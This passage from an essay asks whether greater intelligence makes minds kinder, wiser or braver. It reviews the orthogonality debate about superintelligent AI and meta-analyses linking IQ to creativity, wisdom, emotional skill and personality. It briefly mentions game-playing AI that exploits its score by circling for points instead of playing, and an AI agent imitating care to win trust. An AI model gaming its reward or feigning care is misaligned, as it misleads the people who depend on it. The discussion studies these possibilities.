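Yudkowsky now treats the orthogonality thesis as a reason to fear superintelligence, but as a young man he believed that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 essay, he recalls his parents telling him that maturity and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who talked this way didn't understand intelligence. When someone told him that being a good person took wisdom rather than intelligence, he thought they were in denial. He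 reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee.

Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky on a mailing list in 1998. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but thought it was a separate question whether it would act accordingly. He concluded that its builders should give it strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that people would make mistakes in writing down the values, so they should build a machine that looked for the correct ones.

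Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recognized that he had assumed "should" was something that makes a mind act, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He had never stated or defended this assumption.

His doubts began in 2000, as he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He wondered what a superintelligence would do if pure logic gave it no motives. People, including the donor funding his institute, would still prefer not to die. So he tried to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine, which made him think about morality in technical detail for the first time.

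He gave up the belief a few years later, while planning a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes. *My Naturalistic Awakening* explains that he now had three examples of something that steers the future towards a narrow set of outcomes: this effect, natural selection and human intelligence. He came to see an intelligent mind as a model that predicts the results of possible actions, combined with a ranking of those results, which could be any ranking at all. He realised that the AI he had once planned would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

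How far this should persuade others depends on whether minds have two such separable parts. Roko, a commenter on the essay, objected that his own mind didn't work this way. Even one possible mind with this structure would support Bostrom's thesis, since the ranking could be anything. But that wouldn't show that human minds have this structure, or that the AI systems people build will have it.

### Would a better reasoner find the moral facts?

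The opposing case begins with the idea that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, a mind that is better than humans at discovering every other kind of truth should also be better at discovering moral truths.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a reason why this might also affect how the mind behaves (discussed in Dung, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, 2024). He thinks that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove moral sensitivity from a very intelligent system without damaging the rest of its thinking. Railton's claim is about which minds are likely to develop, so it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis as stated.

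In his 2023 post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar claim about likelihood. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a few brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks great intelligence is paired with such goals only when something has caused the mismatch, and he jokingly calls his alternative to the orthogonality thesis the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The name also makes sense statistically, because the correlation between two traits can be expressed as the cosine of an angle. An angle of 90 degrees corresponds to a correlation of zero, and 75 degrees to about 0.26.

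Aaronson argues mainly from history. He credits education with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery. He also argues that the best scientists of the 1930s mostly despised Hitler, with Werner Heisenberg among the few exceptions, and that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted cleverer people.

The war is a weaker example than Aaronson suggests, because Germany dismissed its Jewish academics, so many of the scientists who left had little choice, and because the winning side included Stalin. His point about education is better, but the people who became kinder through education already had some sympathy to extend. Someone can believe that learning improves people and still doubt that it would improve a mind that started without sympathy. Aaronson has since become less confident. In a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that he doesn't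 know whether an AI's goals and abilities are orthogonal in the sense that matters in practice, and he wants governments to be more cautious.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from premises that Bostrom accepts. He argues that nobody can write out a complicated goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, or paperclips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. The machine must therefore learn its final goal. This looks impossible, because learning requires a standard, which would then be the machine's real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine would adjust its provisional goals and beliefs until they fitted together, much as people gradually work out what they really want from life.

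Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine to consider others. It would have to plan consistently with its own future versions. But software can be copied, so there is no sharp line between a future version of the machine and a different machine that continues its project. He thinks there is no sharp line between the machine and its designers either, so it would treat their purposes as part of its own goal. It would realise that they wanted paperclips to hold paper, and that holding paper is no use without people. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, and Petersen thinks that reconciling everyone's goals is more or less what ethics is.

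The step back to the designers is the hardest to accept. Children often understand exactly what their parents hoped for and want something else, without being incoherent. A machine might depend more on its designers' intentions, because it would start with fewer wants of its own. But coherence alone wouldn't make it good. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

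Petersen gives his conclusion a probability of only about 30%, because it depends on several claims that are each plausible but must all be true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If a machine's only goal were to make as many copies as possible of one exactly specified object, it would have nothing to learn, and Petersen thinks humanity would be in serious trouble.

### From knowing what is good to wanting it

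Dung argues that even if a superintelligence were the best moral philosopher in history, it might not care about morality. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to adopt a different goal, because the change would usually mean fewer paperclips. In his own summary of the article, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. Judged by that goal, starting to want the other side to win would be bad.

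But people sometimes change their deepest goals. Petersen's example is Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. Dung replies that a human's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This doesn't help much, because Scrooge changed in an important way even though his love of money wasn't a basic drive. Dung also replies that humans may differ from machines in this respect. That is more convincing, but it allows that knowing better could change what people want.

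Some philosophers accept a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Olle Häggström, whose argument Dung examines, combines this view with the claims that moral facts exist and that a mind can know them. Together, the three claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would want to do what is right.

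Specialists are divided on these premises. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who study the foundations of ethics leaned towards the view that moral facts exist, and 41% leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would lean towards both. Dung thinks that people who believe in moral facts are more likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

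Yudkowsky responds by rejecting internalism. Caplan (2016), an economist, quotes him as listing "moral internalism is false" as part of the orthogonality thesis. Dung shows that the thesis doesn't depend on internalism being false. Internalists know that some people can write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull to act on them, but they deny that such people are making real moral judgements. They would likewise deny that a machine really judges killing to be wrong if it calls killing wrong and then kills everyone. That changes how philosophers should describe the machine but doesn't make it any less dangerous.

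Defenders of Bostrom's thesis need to show only that one possible mind could understand goodness without caring about it. People who expect intelligence to make minds good must show that moral facts exist, that reasoning can find them, and that knowing them creates a desire strong enough to outweigh the mind's other desires. Dung points out that opponents of the thesis could avoid these difficulties by showing that a mind can't acquire certain abilities unless it already has certain goals.

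Dung thinks that current AI is evidence against this view. Developers can train a game-playing system to pursue almost any score they choose, and some systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. But he admits that it is an open question whether developers could do the same with a system that has a very wide range of real-world abilities. Experiments on the values that developers train into AI are relevant to this question, as studies of kindness and IQ are to the equivalent question about people.

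### Love

A mind can understand love in detail without loving anyone. A con artist who courts a lonely widow has to know what she longs for and how a devoted man would behave, and he may know this better than a man who really loves her. A more intelligent con artist would predict her behavior better and steal more from her.

One objection is that nobody can fully understand love without having felt it. That may be true, but the con artist might have loved somebody once. He might even have to imagine loving the widow to play the part. He could do that, as an actor can, and still take her money.

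Intelligence makes love more useful to the person who receives it. A devoted parent who mistakes meningitis for flu may do great harm. Love can also come first and improve understanding, because people who care about someone pay attention to them for years.

An intelligent mind also has selfish reasons to treat people well, because people stop helping those who cheat them. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post, argues along these lines that Hume's point applies better to an agent's final goal than to how the agent pursues it. But such behaviour lasts only as long as it benefits the agent. It differs from love, although in ordinary circumstances the two may look the same for years.

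Bostrom describes one way self-interest could lead an agent to value something for its own sake. If others could inspect the agent's goals, they might refuse to deal with it unless it valued keeping its promises in this way. An agent that could rewrite its goals would then have a reason to adopt that value and perhaps, by the same reasoning, to start caring about its partners. This is probably the best argument that intelligence could lead to love. But it requires partners who can tell genuine care from a good imitation, and a more intelligent agent will be better at imitating care.

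### Courage

Knowledge can remove groundless fear. A nervous passenger who learns how rarely airliners crash may board more calmly, but hasn't become braver, because there was never much danger. Arieti, in *Interpreting Plato*, raises this problem for the *Laches*: people who know they will win don't need courage. An intelligent person can also foresee dangers that others miss, and so have more to fear.

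Bloomfield argues that practical wisdom is necessary for courage but not sufficient. When the danger is real, a brave person needs to know how likely an attempt is to succeed, which takes experience, and what is worth the risk. He gives the example of someone who sees a child drifting down a river and runs ahead of the child before diving in.

Suppose a firefighter thinks that entering a burning house has a 40% chance of saving the child inside and a 10% chance of killing the firefighter. If only those two lives matter, going in is worthwhile when the firefighter values the child's life more than a quarter as much as their own, since 0.4 times the child's value is then greater than 0.1 times the firefighter's. A more intelligent firefighter could estimate the two chances better, but even accurate estimates don't determine how much the child's life should count. A firefighter who gave it no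 weight would stay outside.

Bloomfield would reply that knowing what is worth dying for is a kind of knowledge. He concludes that people who fight for evil causes aren't truly courageous, which makes good values part of the definition of courage. But a soldier who holds his position for a terrible cause still has something that a deserter with the same beliefs lacks, and most people would call it courage.

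A firefighter who has decided to enter a burning building may still freeze at the door. Because the decision is already made, more calculation won't help, but practice might. Bloomfield notes that people can train themselves to control their breathing and stay calm in danger, and that this is part of what military boot camp is for.

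## Tests of creativity, wisdom and emotional skill compared with IQ scores

Psychologists can study whether clever people are usually creative, wise or perceptive about emotions by giving the same people an IQ test and a test of the other trait. They can test these traits by setting tasks and scoring the answers, instead of asking people to describe themselves. Both tests then measure people at their best, so a low correlation can't result from comparing best performance with usual behaviour.

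### Creativity

In the most common task, alternate uses, participants have a few minutes to list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object, such as a brick. The simplest score is the number of acceptable answers (fluency). Researchers may also count the different kinds of use a person lists (flexibility) or rate how rare or inventive the ideas are (originality). Someone who suggests using a brick as a doorstop, a paperweight and a bookend would score three for fluency but low on flexibility, because all three uses rely on the brick's weight.

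Kyung Hee Kim's 2005 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and creativity. In 2021, Gerwig and colleagues combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found a corrected correlation of 0.25. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, a 2026 study by Chiang and colleagues in Hong Kong, cites both results and adds that Gerwig's figure rose to 0.37 when the setting felt like a test, participants were told to be creative, and their responses were scored for originality. At 0.37, the best guess for someone with an IQ of 130 is the 77th percentile in creativity, compared with the 69th at 0.25.

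The instruction to be creative probably matters because people then have to notice when an idea is obvious, reject it and search for another, which is closer to what IQ tests require. People told only to list many uses can write down whatever comes to mind.

Two ordinary mental tests typically correlate at between 0.3 and 0.4, given how much of the variation in scores *g* accounts for. The meta-analytic averages therefore suggest that creativity is only distantly related to the abilities in an IQ test. But *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, by Selina Weiss and colleagues, lists recent studies that found correlations between 0.40 and 0.51, especially when they used a broad set of tests. Combining tests cancels out some of the peculiarities of each task. These higher correlations are about what one would expect if creative ability were one of the narrower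 abilities under *g*.

Chiang and colleagues tested 9,358 Hong Kong pupils aged 6 to 20 and found a correlation of only 0.123 between intelligence and fluency, so the two shared about 1.5% of their variation. Different cohorts received different prompts, including a newspaper, a square and a pen, and cohort accounted for about 12% of the variation in fluency. The choice of prompt may therefore have affected fluency scores more than intelligence did.

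Fluency scores also depend partly on how willing people are to share their ideas. A pupil who thinks of a rude or silly use for a newspaper may decide not to write it down. Chiang and colleagues mention a study in which Israelis scored higher than South Koreans on alternate uses. The researchers suggested that Koreans might hold back more unconventional ideas. If so, even a timed creativity test measures disposition as well as ability.

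Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* that tests of divergent thinking predict some kinds of creative performance. But a high score doesn't guarantee creative achievement, which also takes knowledge and years of work, so the best evidence about achievement comes from following people through their lives.

### Does intelligence stop mattering at an IQ of 120?

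According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and is unrelated to it above that. If this were true, creativity would be separate from intelligence only in the roughly one in eleven people who score above 120.

Researchers traditionally tested the threshold hypothesis by dividing people at an IQ of 120 and calculating the correlation between IQ and creativity in each group. A weaker correlation in the upper group seemed to confirm the threshold. Weiss and colleagues explain that this method is misleading, partly because of range restriction: most people with IQs above 120 are only slightly above it, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line with a correlation of 0.25. In a large sample, the correlation would be about 0.21 below 120 and 0.10 above it, even though intelligence mattered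 equally in both groups. Tests also have few questions hard enough to separate very able people from one another, which weakens the upper correlation further.

A better method, segmented regression, fits two straight lines that meet at a bend. A computer finds the bend that best fits the data, and researchers then test whether the slope changes by more than chance would produce. Jauk and colleagues did this in 2013 with 297 adults. Shi and colleagues report that Jauk's team found the bend at an IQ of about 86 for the number of ideas, 104 for producing two original ideas and 120 for producing many original ideas. They found no bend for creative achievement, which was linked to intelligence across the whole range.

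Shi and colleagues applied the same method to 568 Chinese schoolchildren, most of them 11 or 12 years old. For a combined creativity score, the bend came at an IQ of 110. The score's correlation with IQ was 0.36 below that point and −0.04 above it. The narrower range of IQs in the upper group can't easily explain a drop this large, since it alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.2. However, the researchers chose the dividing point by searching for one that made the two groups differ, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

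Weiss and colleagues found no threshold in either of two samples, 456 young Austrians and 438 adults, using three different methods. Their study is a weak test of a threshold at 120, because only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other scored above it. With so few people, a correlation could easily be off by 0.3. But they also cite two earlier studies, of 1,328 and 1,070 students, that deliberately included many gifted pupils and found no threshold either.

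The Hong Kong pupils attended an enrichment programme and had an average IQ of about 120, so thousands of them were above the supposed threshold. Chiang and colleagues compared models using BIC, a score that is lower, and so better, when a model fits the data well and higher when it is more complicated. A model with a bend at 120 scored about 7 points worse than a straight line. A model with a bend at 102 scored about 2 points better, which by the usual approximation means odds of only about three to one in its favour.

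The authors are more confident in the bend at 102 than this suggests. A separate significance test also supported a bend somewhere, and when they repeatedly resampled the data, the bend almost always fell between 97 and 104. But resampling only shows where a bend fits best, and some bend will fit best even if the true relationship is straight. Only about a tenth of the pupils would have had IQs below 102, and children who get into an enrichment programme with an average IQ may have other strengths that make them unusual. The bend also moved with age, from about 110 in children under 10 to about 95 in the oldest teenagers.

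Even if the bend at an IQ of 102 is real, pupils with higher IQs still tended to produce more ideas above it. Ten extra IQ points went with about one more idea below the bend and about 0.3 more above it. Neither effect is large, since the pupils produced between 11 and 12 ideas on average.

Estimates of the threshold vary so much between countries that a fixed limit in the human mind seems unlikely. Chiang and colleagues cite a study that placed it at 128 in Russia and 100 in the United Arab Emirates, though the margin of error for the Emirati figure ran from 76 to 124. They suggest that culture may move the threshold, but accept that it may instead affect how people respond to the tests. Weiss and colleagues think researchers should abandon the idea because nobody has given a good reason to expect a threshold. The link between IQ and creativity may still flatten gradually, but the larger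 studies offer little support for a threshold at 120.

### Intelligence as a necessary condition

The psychologist J. P. Guilford thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for divergent thinking, but not sufficient. With Paul Christensen, he plotted creativity against intelligence for many tasks. In 20 of the 25 plots for verbal tasks, the points formed a rough triangle, with hardly anyone combining low intelligence and high creativity. Guilford often gets the credit for the threshold hypothesis, but Weiss and colleagues stress that he saw no threshold, because average creativity rose smoothly with intelligence.

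The average can rise smoothly even when the scores form a triangle. For example, if people with an IQ of 85 had anywhere from 0 to 10 ideas, and people with an IQ of 115 had anywhere from 0 to 20, the average would double from 5 to 10. Higher intelligence would raise the maximum but not the minimum, so many people with an IQ of 115 would still have fewer ideas than the most prolific people with an IQ of 85.

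Necessary condition analysis measures this kind of relationship. The researcher draws a ceiling line along the top of the points on a graph and calculates what fraction of the graph lies empty above it. Shi and colleagues obtained fractions between 0.23 and 0.26 for their creativity scores. By convention, a fraction from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as a medium effect.

A correlation depends on everybody in the sample, while this ceiling depends on the most creative people at each level of intelligence, so the two can support very different conclusions. For example, owning a lottery ticket is only weakly correlated with winning the jackpot, because nearly all ticket holders lose, but nobody wins without a ticket. A low correlation between IQ and creativity therefore doesn't show that people can be creative without intelligence.

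Weiss and colleagues object that the method ignores sampling error and is very sensitive to unusual cases, since one highly creative person with a low IQ can move the whole ceiling. The corner of the graph for low intelligence and high creativity would also be nearly empty if the two traits were unrelated, because extreme scores are rare. Among 568 children, chance alone would put only two or three in both the bottom 7% for intelligence and the top 7% for creativity. An empty corner is therefore suggestive at best, unless researchers compare it with what unrelated traits would produce.

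### Wisdom

A well-known test of wisdom, developed by a research group in Berlin, asks people to think aloud about a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answers for knowledge of life, knowledge of how to handle its problems, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values, and handling of uncertainty. Someone who says only that the girl is too young would score poorly. They might do better by asking whether she is pregnant, what her parents are like, and whether people marry at that age where she lives.

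Igor Grossmann's test of wise reasoning is similar, but it describes a conflict in more detail and asks people how it will develop. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) illustrates wise reasoning with a letter to an advice columnist. The writer's husband insists on showing visiting friends his favourite political clips, and she wants to know how to stop him. A wise adviser might point out that she doesn't know why he does it, that he may lose interest after the election, and that their friends have interests too. An intelligent but self-centred person might start a fight by listing every time he has done it.

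Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, combined results from these and other tests. Intelligence correlated at 0.15 with wisdom when raters scored people's answers. When people described their own wisdom in questionnaires, the correlation was 0.03, which is not significantly different from zero.

There are good reasons not to rely on the questionnaires. Wise people may rate themselves modestly because they know their limits, while foolish people may rate themselves highly. Scores on some of the questionnaires correlate with a tendency to describe oneself flatteringly. The questionnaires also measure something different. *Looking Beyond Linear* explains that some psychologists define wisdom mainly by personality, motives and feelings, including compassion for other people, and there is little reason to expect intelligence tests to predict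 those.

Results for the scored tests also depend on what earns points. The Berlin test correlated with intelligence at 0.22. Its raters give credit for knowledge, and intelligent people tend to know more. Grossmann's test correlated with intelligence at only 0.05, and a test of people's insight into their own lives at 0.08. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Across all the wisdom measures, wisdom correlated at 0.21 with tests of acquired knowledge and at 0.07 with tests of abstract reasoning.

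This pattern gives some support to the view that people use their intelligence to learn about life. But some of the overlap comes from similar questions, because the tests of acquired knowledge included questionnaires about practical knowledge. If wise reasoning is mostly humility and seeing other points of view, as Grossmann's scoring implies, these results suggest that intelligence contributes very little to it.

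If wisdom came with time, older people should be wiser. The correlation between wisdom and age was 0.04, and in samples of old people it was −0.11, which may reflect the decline of reasoning ability in later life. Grossmann's test was an exception, with a small positive correlation of 0.11. Nearly all of this evidence compares people of different ages at one moment, so it can't separate the effects of ageing from the effects of being born in different periods. The intelligence-plus-time argument predicts that the link between intelligence and wisdom grows stronger with age. Dong and colleagues did not examine this, so their results don't test the argument directly.

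The wisdom measures correlate with one another at only about 0.20 to 0.40, so no outside trait is likely to predict all of them well. A correlation of 0.15 with IQ looks less weak by comparison. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, accept that findings about wisdom depend considerably on how researchers define and measure it.

People's wisdom also changes from day to day. Grossmann and Brienza report that a person's expressions of humility and open-mindedness vary over several days at least as much as average levels differ between people. They cite King Solomon, who was famous for his wisdom as a judge but foolish in his private life. A single test is therefore a noisy measure of how wise someone usually is. The daily swings also suggest that wisdom isn't purely an ability and that people seem to have the capacity for it most of the time but use it only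 some of the time, since abilities such as vocabulary don't change this much from one day to the next.

Research on children suggests a closer connection. In *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* (2021), Demetriou, Liakos and Kizilyürek call wisdom "intelligence at its best" and put its correlation with intelligence at around 0.3, higher than Dong and colleagues' estimate. They argue that children develop the thinking skills wisdom requires in early and middle childhood, as part of ordinary intellectual growth. These skills include recognising that one might be wrong and that other people see things differently.

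A weak correlation among adults can't refute this, because nearly all adults have these basic skills and a correlation only reflects differences between people. Demetriou and colleagues agree, though, that many intelligent people aren't wise. They think wisdom also requires empathy, openness, ethical motives and experience of life's difficulties, and that schools should teach it deliberately.

Wisdom might still require a minimum level of intelligence. Dong and Fournier looked for such minimums in a 2022 paper, *What are the necessary conditions for wisdom?* In a later summary for general readers, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier say this work suggests that wisdom requires only average intelligence, and that "beyond that intelligence ceases to matter." A lack of people with low intelligence and high wisdom could support the first claim, but the second requires evidence that the relationship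 levels off above average intelligence, as the similar claim about creativity does. The history of the supposed creativity threshold at an IQ of 120 is a reason to be cautious about claiming another.

According to the same summary, intelligent people's advice about difficult dilemmas tends to be rated wiser, but researchers don't know whether such people act as wisely when the dilemma is their own.

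### Emotional skill

Tests of emotional understanding work much like other multiple-choice tests. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts published one in 2008, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding. A typical question describes an unwanted event becoming less likely and asks what the person involved will probably feel. The right answer is relief, and the other options include hope and regret. MacCann and Roberts took the answers from a psychological theory about which situations produce which emotions. Other tests count an answer as correct if most people, or most experts, choose it. On those tests, understanding emotions better than the experts do is unlikely to raise someone's score.

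In *Emotional intelligence is a second-stratum factor of intelligence* (2014), MacCann and colleagues gave nearly 700 college students emotional tasks and standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, spatial ability and other abilities. They found that emotional ability fitted well as one more branch of intelligence under general intelligence (*g*). Students who did well on one emotional task tended to do well on the others and on the standard tests.

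The correlation between IQ scores and tests of emotional understanding is some of the best evidence that what people call a separate gift is partly intelligence. But part of the correlation may reflect vocabulary, because a student who doesn't know exactly what "regret" means will do badly on a written question about it. The tests also measure only whether people understand feelings, not whether they are kind.

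These correlations also partly reflect how the tests were designed. John Mayer, David Caruso and Peter Salovey, who developed the best-known tests of emotional intelligence, argued in 1999 that such a test should correlate moderately with existing intelligence tests. A very low correlation would suggest that it wasn't measuring a form of intelligence, and a very high one that it wasn't measuring anything new. Researchers who follow this rule will tend to keep tests with moderate correlations. Those who study wisdom and creativity face similar pressure, because there would be little demand for a wisdom test that ranked people exactly as an IQ test does. A low or moderate correlation is therefore weaker evidence of separateness than it would be if nobody had wanted the tests to differ from IQ tests.

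### Rational thinking

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West argue that IQ tests also miss much of what people mean by good thinking. In *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability* (2008), they compared American students' susceptibility to well-known reasoning errors with their scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam that correlates strongly with *g*.

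Students with high and low scores were about equally prone to many errors, such as moving their estimates towards an arbitrary number they had just seen (anchoring) and judging evidence more favourably when it supported their own side (myside bias). Students with higher scores made some other errors less often. For example, when offered a prize for drawing a coloured bean, many people prefer a tray with 8 coloured beans out of 100 to a tray with 1 out of 10, although the smaller tray gives the better chance.

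Stanovich and West argue that ability helps people only once they realise there is something to work out. In the bean problem, people have both trays in view and can see from the numbers that there is something to calculate. In a typical anchoring experiment, each person sees only one of the arbitrary numbers and gets no warning that it is affecting their answer. So a clever person can have the reasoning ability to correct a mistake and never use it. The difference between capacity and disposition therefore also exists within a trait that seems purely intellectual.

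Their participants were all university students, and this narrow range of ability probably made the link look weaker than it is. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a comprehensive test of rational thinking, and its total score correlated at about 0.7 with a combined measure of mental ability. The two scores therefore share about half their variation, far more than mental ability shares with wisdom or with a single creativity task. Overall rationality is closely tied to measured intelligence, even though particular biases are not.

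Myside bias is probably the exception that matters most for wisdom. The woman who lists all her husband's offences is collecting evidence for her own side. Given Stanovich and West's results, a higher IQ might help her think of more offences, but it wouldn't make her much less likely to collect evidence this way.

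## Kindness, courage, patience and drive compared with IQ scores

Psychologists usually find out how kind or hard-working people are by asking them. On a questionnaire, people might rate how much they agree that they finish what they start, or that they feel sorry for those worse off than themselves. Economists prefer to offer people choices involving money, and a few researchers have studied people in real danger.

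### Personality questionnaires

In *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), the psychologists Stanek and Ones combined 1,325 studies of more than two million people. About two-thirds of the correlations came from the United States. Stanek and Ones corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires and mental tests, but not for range restriction.

The table gives some of their correlations with general mental ability, which is roughly *g*. The first column of figures comes from the appendix *Intelligence-Personality Relations*. The second comes from *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, which leaves out by far the largest study, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960.

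| Trait | All studies | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (getting along with others) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Nurturance | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooperation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness (self-discipline and organisation) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Persistence | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Self-control | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
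| Openness (interest in ideas, art and new experiences) | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Most of these correlations are so close to zero that knowing someone's IQ barely helps predict the trait. Openness correlates more strongly, mainly because it includes an interest in ideas, which correlates with intelligence at 0.40. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, and people who enjoy thinking probably learn more.

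Compassion and industriousness also look like large exceptions, but both results depend heavily on one survey, Project Talent. About 99% of the people in the compassion data took part in it. Without that survey, only 3,021 of them remain and the correlation for compassion disappears, while the correlation for industriousness falls by more than half. Stanek and Ones take both results seriously, and suggest that compassion towards people outside the family earns goodwill that later helps the compassionate person.

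Although Project Talent might be the better study, because it tested ordinary pupils with a wide range of ability, a narrower range in the other studies would have weakened a correlation of 0.26, not removed it. Including Project Talent also raises the correlation of intelligence with several other good traits, such as a liking for order (from −0.03 to 0.17), being energetic (from 0.09 to 0.23) and having an even temper (from 0.08 to 0.29). Pupils who read poorly may have misunderstood the questions, and abler pupils may have noticed which answers sounded good. Either would make the abler pupils look more admirable than they were.

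A second meta-analysis supports the lower figures. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 272 studies of 162,636 people. They analysed four widely used questionnaires separately, whereas Stanek and Ones grouped scales from many different questionnaires under common names. Compassion correlated with intelligence at 0.10 on one questionnaire and 0.01 on another. Industriousness correlated at −0.06, so the more intelligent people described themselves as very slightly lazier. (These figures are not corrected for measurement error, but correcting such small numbers would barely change them.)

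One of the four questionnaires measures honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Honesty-humility correlated with intelligence at 0.02 among about 32,000 people. Of the traits it covers, lack of greed had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.06.

Results vary more than these averages suggest. When researchers used the WAIS, a long IQ test that an examiner gives to one person at a time, agreeableness correlated with intelligence at 0.12. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.24 in a sample of 299 Spanish students. The WAIS result deserves some weight because it comes from a better test and at least 16 studies, but a correlation of 0.12 is still weak.

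Anglim and colleagues also checked for curved relationships, which a correlation near zero can hide, and found very little sign of them.

These results also bear on the intelligence-plus-time argument. If intelligent people gradually learned to be kind, the link between intelligence and agreeableness should be stronger in older people. That link was 0.02 in samples with an average age under 18, 0.00 between 18 and 59, and −0.01 from 60 upwards. The link between intelligence and openness was stronger in older samples, rising from 0.12 in the youngest to 0.26 in the oldest. The comparison is rough, because the age groups contain different people and only a handful of studies covered the oldest group, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence makes people kinder as they get older.

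### How much self-reports can hide

People are not very good at judging themselves. Anglim and colleagues cite a finding that even people's ratings of their own intelligence correlate at only about 0.33 with their test scores. If researchers measured intelligence by questionnaire, they might conclude that it had little to do with what intelligence tests measure. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that conclusions about personality and ability often depend as much on how the traits are measured as on the traits themselves.

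Suppose questionnaires measure kindness only as well as people's self-ratings measure intelligence, a correlation of 0.33. If the true correlation between intelligence and kindness were 0.50, studies would find about 0.17 (0.50 × 0.33), as long as errors in people's ratings of their own kindness were unrelated to their intelligence. Studies actually find roughly zero, which is good evidence against a strong link. They could easily miss a weak one, because a true correlation of 0.10 would appear as only 0.03.

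The errors may well depend on intelligence, though. People judge themselves partly by comparison with those around them, so a surgeon may call herself lazy because she works shorter hours than other surgeons. If intelligent people tend to have hard-working colleagues, self-ratings would understate any real link between intelligence and hard work. Ratings by friends or colleagues would help, although they have their own biases.

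Even a true correlation of zero between kindness and IQ would describe only differences between people. Almost everyone can recognise that another person is in pain, and nobody could be compassionate without that ability. Kindness may therefore need a good deal of intelligence, broadly defined, even if extra IQ points add nothing to it.

### Manipulative people

Intelligence might instead make people more willing to exploit others, because clever people are more likely to get away with it. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) call this the "evil genius" hypothesis. They contrast it with a "compensatory" hypothesis, in which less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they find it harder to succeed honestly.

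They tested both ideas using three traits that psychologists call the dark triad: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Narcissists feel superior and want admiration, Machiavellians manipulate people without scruples, and psychopaths lack remorse and empathy. Across 48 samples that excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, the average correlations with intelligence were between −0.05 and 0.03, which gave little support to either idea.

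*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, included criminal offenders. Intelligence correlated at about 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and at −0.08 with psychopathy. The impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy accounted for the negative link, while superficial charm and manipulativeness were unrelated to intelligence. Most of the psychopathy studies used a checklist that trained assessors fill in from interviews and records. This makes the result more convincing than one from questionnaires, which psychopaths might answer dishonestly.

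One result in the same meta-analysis doesn't fit. Seven research teams supplied original data on 966 people. Psychopathy and intelligence correlated at −0.32 in the combined data, but at only about −0.1 in most of the separate data sets. Each data set may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But combining groups can also create a correlation. If the people in one prison had lower IQs and higher psychopathy scores than the people in another, the two traits would correlate in the combined data even if they were unrelated within each prison.

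Manipulative people do not seem to be unusually perceptive either, though some individuals may be. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of empathy, found that the ability to understand what other people think and feel correlated at −0.23 with psychopathy and −0.09 with Machiavellianism, and had no clear link with narcissism.

### Patience and risk

Researchers usually measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of $1,000 now or $4,000 in ten years. Psychologists use the term "delay discounting" for the tendency to prefer the earlier reward.

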